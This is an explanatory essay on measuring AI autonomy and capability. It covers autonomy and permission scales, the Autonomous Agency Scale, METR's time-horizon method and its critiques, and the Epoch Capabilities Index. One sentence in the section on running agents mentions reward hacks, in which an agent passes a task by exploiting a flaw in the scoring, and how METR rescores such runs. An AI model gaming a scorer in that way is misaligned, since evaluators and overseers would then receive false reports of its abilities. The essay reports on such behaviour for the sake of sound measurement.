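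Autonomy alone is a poor guide to those tiers, as two of Safin and Balta's examples show. An agent that scans new legislation unsupervised and posts summaries on an internal page is highly autonomous but can do little damage. An agent that updates official records or sends formal notices when an official clicks a button has hardly any autonomy, yet its mistakes may be hard to undo. Safin and Balta therefore add a second five-level scale for what an agent can reach and change, which runs from drafting text to making changes that are hard to reverse.

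*Separating Capability from Permission*, a 2026 paper by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, also gives each agent two levels, but one is for capability and the other for permission. Reviewers first assess capability, which caps the permission level, and then lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. The coding agent would probably have capability level 4, the level for advanced coding agents, and permission level 3, where an agent's actions need approval or must be reversible. The paper counts code changes as reversible and commands to a chemical plant as irreversible. Two levels are less convenient than one, but they make clear that this agent can do more than its owners allow.

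### Scoring what a system does while idle

The role-based ladders and the time horizon all start with a task that somebody has assigned. Presgraves, an independent researcher, points out in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) that a system could do such tasks superbly and do nothing between them. The scale is therefore meant to score self-initiation. It has six levels: dormant (0), responsive (1), conditioned, or following rules or schedules (2), contextual (3), self-directed (4) and sovereign (5). Presgraves applies these levels to seven dimensions, such as memory across sessions and forming goals. Each dimension gets an "active" score for behaviour during a user's task or conversation, and an "ambient" score for behaviour while nobody is using the system.

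A system must pass the "Idle-Gap Test" to receive an ambient score of 4. The rater checks whether the system keeps working during a period with no user prompts, scheduled triggers or outside events. Work triggered by a schedule scores 2, and work triggered by an outside event scores at most 3.

A timer does not count as a schedule if it only gives the system computing time and the content of the output comes from the system's internal state. An agent that posts a quotation every hour scores 2, but one that wakes up periodically and expresses whatever its current state produces can score 4. This distinction is hard to apply to language models. If a developer gives a model a memory and an hourly instruction to do whatever seems useful, nobody could predict its output from the timer. The model might therefore qualify as self-directed, even though a person set the timer and wrote the instruction.

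Presgraves rated six systems, and only Airi, a companion AI that Presgraves built, scored 4 while idle. That result depends on the exception, because Airi runs partly on a timer. Presgraves acknowledges that a rater who rejected the exception would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applied to all six dimensions on which Airi scored 4, its ambient average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, compared with 1.86 for Hermes, an agent that does scheduled work overnight.

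The evidence is also uneven, because Presgraves had used Airi for about eleven months but scored the other systems from their documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026. Nobody else has rated any of the six. Presgraves discloses these weaknesses and calls the scores provisional.

### How much the averages depend on the numbering

The active scores can still serve as a test of what happens when someone averages ordinal levels.

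| System | Cognitive autonomy | Temporal persistence | Environ-mental agency | Social agency | Creative agency | Self-awareness | Goal formation | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 26 | 3.71 |
| Hermes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 2.43 |
| Manus | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 2.43 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 2.29 |
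| Siri | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1.71 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 1.57 |

Presgraves warns that the averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, and that nobody has established either. Renumbering ordinal levels can change the order of their averages, but this ranking does not depend on equal gaps. From highest to lowest, Claude Code's scores are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, and Siri's are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. Claude Code's score is at least as high in every position, so its total stays ahead under any renumbering that keeps the levels in order. The same comparison works for every other pair in the table except Hermes and Manus, which tie.

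The ratios are much less stable. The definitions don't set the distance between levels, so although Claude Code's total is 1.33 times Siri's, this doesn't show that it is a third more autonomous. Someone who thinks the higher levels are further apart could renumber 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Claude Code would then have 22 points and Siri 13, a ratio of 1.69, and the evidence doesn't favor either ratio.

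The choice of weights has a limited effect on how these agents rank. Claude Code leads Siri by two levels on cognitive autonomy and by one each on environmental agency, creative agency and goal formation, for a total of five levels. Siri leads by one level on temporal persistence, the ability to keep memory and identity across sessions. If the other six dimensions have equal weight, Siri overtakes Claude Code only when temporal persistence counts more than five times as much as each of them. No set of weights could put Siri ahead of Manus or Hermes, because it does not score higher than either of them on any dimension.

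Mistakes in the scores are a bigger threat to the ranking. Claude Code trails Manus by one level on one dimension, so a second rater could easily produce a tie. Claude Code's 4 for environmental agency is also questionable. The published test for that level requires a system to monitor and act on its surroundings "without task prompts", but Presgraves justifies the score by citing things Claude Code does during a task, such as editing files and running code. A score of 3 would reduce its lead over Siri from four points to three.

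The ranking also depends on whether anyone is using the systems. ChatGPT ranks last on the active average but third on the ambient average, where it scores 0.86, ahead of Manus at 0.71 and Claude Code at 0.57. This is mostly because of features that do research overnight and run scheduled tasks. Presgraves sensibly keeps the two averages separate, since a merged ranking would depend on how much weight idle time received.

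## How are task results turned into a time horizon?

A time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, whereas an autonomy level has no unit. METR gives an AI agent tasks that people have already been timed doing, measures how the agent's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer, and reports the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number to 228.

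### Choosing the tasks

The tasks come from three suites. Nearly all of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the result.

| Suite | Type of work | Human time per task | Tasks in first version | Tasks in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | Single steps in a developer's work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | Varied software tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
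| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research engineering | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |

In a three-second task, the model has to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent has to write code for graphics processors that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR needed the very short tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing that takes a person longer than a few seconds.

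METR groups tasks that are variations on each other into families. Version 1.1 has 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. A model that is good at one task in a family will probably be good at the others, so counting every task equally would let a few large families dominate the result. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

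### Timing people

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the first version, it collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR uses only the successful attempts to calculate a task's length. People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts on the more substantial tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, so METR discarded nearly half of the times for those tasks.

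When several people succeed at a task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of their n completion times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean suits a method that works with logarithms of time, and it reduces the influence of one very slow person.

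*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task in version 1.1, but that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks because METR had no valid human times for them. These estimates are more common among the longest tasks. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend mostly on tasks with estimated lengths.

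### Running the AI agents

METR combines each model with a scaffold, which METR chooses and adjusts using a small separate set of tasks. The resulting agent attempts every task several times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six as the current number.

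METR counts every run as a pass or a failure. When a task produces a score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a passing threshold based on human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target that human contractors had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore those runs.

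### Fitting the curve

AI agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. METR describes this decline with a separate S-shaped curve for each AI agent. METR (2026) writes the curve as:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
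- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is 0.5. The curve therefore crosses 50% exactly at h. The formula looks simpler when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

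P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^β

Doubling a task's length divides the agent's odds of success by 2^β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

METR uses t and the results of the runs to find the values of h and β that make those results most probable, after applying the family weights. This is close to item response theory, but item response theory would estimate a task's difficulty from the AI agents' own results. METR uses human time as the difficulty, so the time horizon is expressed in units of time. The Epoch Capabilities Index also draws on item response theory, but has no such outside measure of difficulty.

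To find the horizon at another success rate p, put p in place of P and solve for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.7 gives about 0.138, and multiplying that by 4 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes.

The 50% horizon leaves out the slope. A second agent with the same 4-hour horizon but a slope of 1.4 would have different success rates on tasks shorter or longer than 4 hours.

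| Length of task | Success with slope 0.7 | Success with slope 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 62% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 38% | 27% |
| 24 hours | 22% | 8% |

The second agent is better for short jobs and worse for long ones, although both have the same score on METR's main chart. Real agents may differ less than these two. In March 2026, METR compared several types of curve, and the one that gave all agents the same slope best predicted results on tasks held back from the fit. If agents did share a slope, their ranking by 50% horizon would hold at every success rate.

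Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

An error in the fitted slope can also change the 50% figure. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

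### Estimating the uncertainty

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of tasks. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then fits the curve again, and repeats this process many times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

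These intervals are wide. In version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval was even wider in the first version, from 110 to 1,268 minutes around an estimate of 289, and adding long tasks narrowed it.

### The trend

METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Across this period, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is not built into the method.

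Kwa and colleagues trust the trend in time horizons more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for AI agents, every model's horizon comes out too low, but the trend line keeps roughly the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. The reanalysis found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, while the horizons themselves were less robust.

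The choice of years and tasks makes more difference. METR reported the following doubling times in January 2026.

| Models included | First version | Version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimates for 2019 onwards agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for the earliest models. The new tasks steepened the line after 2023. They lowered one GPT-4 model's horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The models had not changed, so some of the apparent acceleration between the two versions came from the choice of tasks. But the doubling time is also shorter for recent years within each version, which the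 change of tasks cannot explain.

Models soon became too capable for the task suite to measure reliably. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do most of the tasks and none were longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

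### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. It also includes METR's own index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

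The horizon has kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it doesn't show by itself that progress sped up during 2026. But growth is clearly faster than the original trend, whose 207-day doubling time would have taken the horizon from o3's 110 minutes to about 13 hours by November 2026, a third of a working week.

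Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months. The 2025 paper's figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023. The published doubling time has almost halved since the method appeared, from seven months to 3.6, but readers who compare 3.6 months with four would conclude that the pace has barely changed.

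Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR had found that about a fifth of such estimates in the old suite were wrong by more than a factor of four. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over many tasks. But if the estimates for the longest tasks were all four times too high, the leading models would appear two doublings, or about seven months, ahead of where they are.

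The update also tested judgment on tasks where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar" on this task, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the ratings suggest that the best came close to being usable. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

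A likely reason for the gap is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Time horizons are hard to measure on judgment tasks. Estimating one requires many tasks, a clear pass or fail on each, and the time a human takes to succeed. METR has only a few such tasks, and people have to score the results. One rating rose from below a threshold to just above it within a year, which is real progress but doesn't provide a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes progress on checkable tasks, and models may be improving faster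 or slower at choosing what to research.

### What the hours do not mean

The hours in a time horizon are human working time, not the length of time an AI agent can work unattended. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages. But an agent might take a whole weekend to do work that a person could do in ten minutes.

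Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as doing a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work between them. METR's longer tasks are supposed to be hard to split up this way. Debugging a complex system is a typical example, since each fix may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

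An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular two-hour job often needs to know which of these groups the job belongs to, and cannot learn that from the horizon.

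METR's task times also come from skilled contractors who start each task with little or no background, like a new employee or a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project would often finish much sooner, so a "two-hour task" on METR's scale may take the person who would normally do it much less than two hours.

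## Is human working time a sound ruler for AI capability?

METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI agents. This is largely true across METR's suite as a whole, where human time accounts for most of the variation in how often agents succeed. People who read METR's chart usually make the stronger assumption that AI difficulty rises by an equal amount each time human time doubles. Every doubling of the time horizon covers the same distance on the chart, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the two are equal only if the stronger assumption holds.

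### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that could take any shape that fitted the results as long as it never fell. All 26 AIs share the same curve, so it converts human time into AI difficulty.

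The fuller of the two models uses item response theory, so it estimates each task's difficulty from the AIs' results and uses human time only as a predictor of that difficulty. It also accounts for the tendency of an AI's repeated runs on one task to agree. If the runs were independent, an AI's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happens 83% of the time, so repeated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

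The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes a person several times longer is hardly any harder for an AI, so a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen the AI's horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 10 points, a 30-minute task 11 and a 5-hour task 15. If an AI's ability rises from 10 to 11, its horizon grows tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes another four points.

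Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a passage from METR's original paper that may explain the flat stretch. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without making it much harder for an AI.

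To check their models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both models scored better on average than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures of prediction error. The improvement is too small to distinguish from chance for most individual AIs, so the evidence comes from pooling them. Most of the gain is in AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

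Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on METR's tasks, and equal steps on it may well be equal gains in ability. But the time labels on its axis can be misleading. In the flat range, a published horizon of "4 minutes" marks a position on an ability scale, and may be quite different from the length of task that the AI completes half the time.

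They recommend publishing two diagnostic plots alongside time horizons. One plots each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI, which makes flat stretches visible. The other shows how likely each AI is to succeed at tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. On METR's data, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon. The plots matter more now that Kinniment and colleagues have added longer tasks, because the nearly straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours.

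### How exact are the hours?

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis dropped that assumption and carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. Random error widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Accounting for failed attempts had a larger effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR leaves them out and so underestimates the length of tasks that defeat many people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published horizon of 5 hours could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours. Doubling times barely changed, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out.

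Thomas Kwa, a main author of the method, warned against reading time horizons too precisely in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note published by METR. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Conventions alone can produce differences of that size, since using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the task lengths by about 25%.

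*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, METR, March 2026) recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under several other modelling assumptions.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
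| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, Barry changed some of the model's failures into successes, and its 50% horizon went down. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Kwa describes a similar effect at the other end of the curve, where better results on tasks that a model rarely solves can lower its 80% horizon.

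The noise correction addresses a different problem, which is that extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Some of the longest tasks in the suite probably rank there only because METR overestimated their length, so strong models get too much credit for solving them. Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to a suite with no noise. The result is rough, since Barry could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

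Most of Barry's reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so the values published in early 2026 were probably somewhat too high for the tasks METR used. But Barry's corrections don't include the failed human attempts, which would raise the horizons. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these calculations.

### When a model runs out of hard tasks

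METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually passes, to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. By early 2026, it had few tasks left that the strongest models usually failed. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between strong models.

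The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because of saturation. When METR's bootstrap draws many of the long tasks that the model failed, the curve crosses 50% at around 5 hours. When it draws few of them, the curve falls more slowly and may not cross 50% until 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. Because the lower end comes from tasks the model attempted and the upper end is an extrapolation, METR had good evidence that the horizon was more than about five hours on its own scale, but little evidence of how much more.

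*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* fairly criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of this interval, which hid from readers that the model might be far ahead of the trend. The post also objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap heavily even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more capable. This objection is weaker because, as Kwa points out, the results of different models are correlated. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, both models' horizons rise together, so METR can be more confident about which model is ahead than the separate intervals suggest.

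METR's new, longer tasks allow the scale to measure more capable AIs, but human time may mean less for tasks that long. Cotra observes that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job among themselves but can usually split a month-long software project into parts. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter jobs, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, and the difference between a one-month and a one-year horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

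### Who was timed, and on which tasks

Witkin thinks METR's data are too flawed to support any conclusion about how fast AI is improving. Other critics focus on the small number of tasks. METR's first suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's measured horizon. Kwa replied, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* by abstractapplic (2025), that good tasks are very expensive to make and that the team had made roughly the minimum needed for acceptable error bars. By January 2026 Kwa agreed that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

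A small suite is also easier to game. METR published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could train a model on similar ones, either to raise its score or because it wanted the model to have those skills anyway. Witkin adds that 11 of the 35 task families he could identify in the first suite had public solutions, and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

Barry's comparison of private and public tasks is a partial answer. METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 as public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%. Nearly all of that fall came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The comparison is decent evidence that most models' results did not come from memorised answers, but it cannot show whether developers trained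 on tasks of the same type. Kwa concedes that such training is hard to avoid, because developers can train on any task that a program can score.

Witkin's most damaging evidence concerns the people METR timed. About three people completed each task in the first version, and METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Witkin argues that most of them therefore earned more by working slowly. They were also unfamiliar with the material. On issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

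METR accepts that its times are probably too long for experts, and presents them as a newcomer's times. That makes the unit coherent, but people can easily leave out this qualification when they repeat the number. If the same ratio held across the suite, a 12-hour horizon would be 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. The effect of hourly pay is harder to judge, because METR did not compare different ways of paying people.

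The tasks are also tidier than most work. An agent rarely has to deal with other people or agents, is seldom penalized for a single mistake, and works in an environment that doesn't change on its own. Kwa and colleagues rated the first suite's longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, and no model in their 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. METR does not dispute that its tasks are tidier than ordinary jobs, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job.

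### What could bend the trend

Many people answer Witkin by saying that the hours may be wrong but the trend is right, since the same errors affect every model. Witkin replies that the errors may grow with the length of the task. An expert can hardly save time on a task that takes anyone ten seconds, but might finish a "ten-hour" task in one hour. METR would then have overstated the length of long tasks more than short ones, and true progress would be slower than the chart suggests.

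Overstating the latest horizon distorts the measured growth rate more over a short period than over a long one. By METR's estimates, the horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. If the 2 seconds were right but the 110 minutes were ten times too high, 8.4 doublings would remain. The doubling time would be just under ten months instead of seven, which is slower but still exponential growth. METR's estimates rose by only 6.5 doublings between one GPT-4 model, at 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, so a tenfold overstatement of the later figure would remove half of them.

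The long-run trend is therefore much better supported than the recent acceleration. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have estimated lengths, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

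A trend can pass all these checks and still change. In January 2026 Kwa reaffirmed a doubling time of six to seven months and a projection that horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. By November METR was reporting horizons of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a working month around mid-2027.

The rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* drops the fixed 50% success threshold and defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. The doubling time over the same period then falls from 6.8 months to 1.9. Part of that difference probably arises because the new horizon is the point where the model and human success curves cross, and when two curves are nearly parallel, a small rise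 in one can move that point a long way. The comparison also depends on why people failed, and Kwa says METR's participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to other kinds of work. Kwa reports that when METR applied its method elsewhere, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have one of one to three minutes on that kind of work. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

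METR found similar exponential growth in the other domains, and a reader of Witkin's article in the AI publication Transformer cited this as a reason to trust the trend. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks share METR's faults, because many of their task times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. This is a good reason not to count each benchmark as independent confirmation. Guessed times would mostly shift the horizons up or down, but training aimed at the tests could steepen every trend at once, and reanalysing METR's data would not reveal it. Witkin still goes too far in concluding that the graph should not change anyone's view of the pace of progress, because growth of several thousandfold is much larger than any error found in the task times.

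In some domains, human time hardly predicts AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The relationship can also fail in software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours, and Kwa does not know why it fails to predict success here.

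An evaluator could still fit a curve to such results and report a horizon in hours. But the curve would be nearly flat, so a slight improvement in the model could move the horizon from minutes to days. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of a task's difficulty in robotics.

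## How are many benchmarks merged into one index, and do the merged abilities rise together?

A capability index combines benchmarks by using AI systems' scores to estimate how hard each one is, so it doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. It can therefore include tests of coding, mathematics, vision and anything else that produces a score between 0% and 100%. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

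Most benchmarks stop being informative within one to three years, a problem the index addresses. GPT-2 was much more capable than OpenAI's first GPT model, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly every question right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so neither benchmark could rank all four models.

### How the ECI works

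In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability rises. It is high when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.
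- σ is the logistic function, as in METR's formula for the time horizon.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate all these numbers together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust these values to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

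The 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, so the method depends on overlapping results to link models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one both took a hard test. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which puts all three models on one scale. Ho and colleagues leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they provide too few of these links.

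The scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65, and Claude 2.0, from July 2023, has 1.40. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are:

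GPT-5: σ(1 × (2.65 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.65)) = 93%

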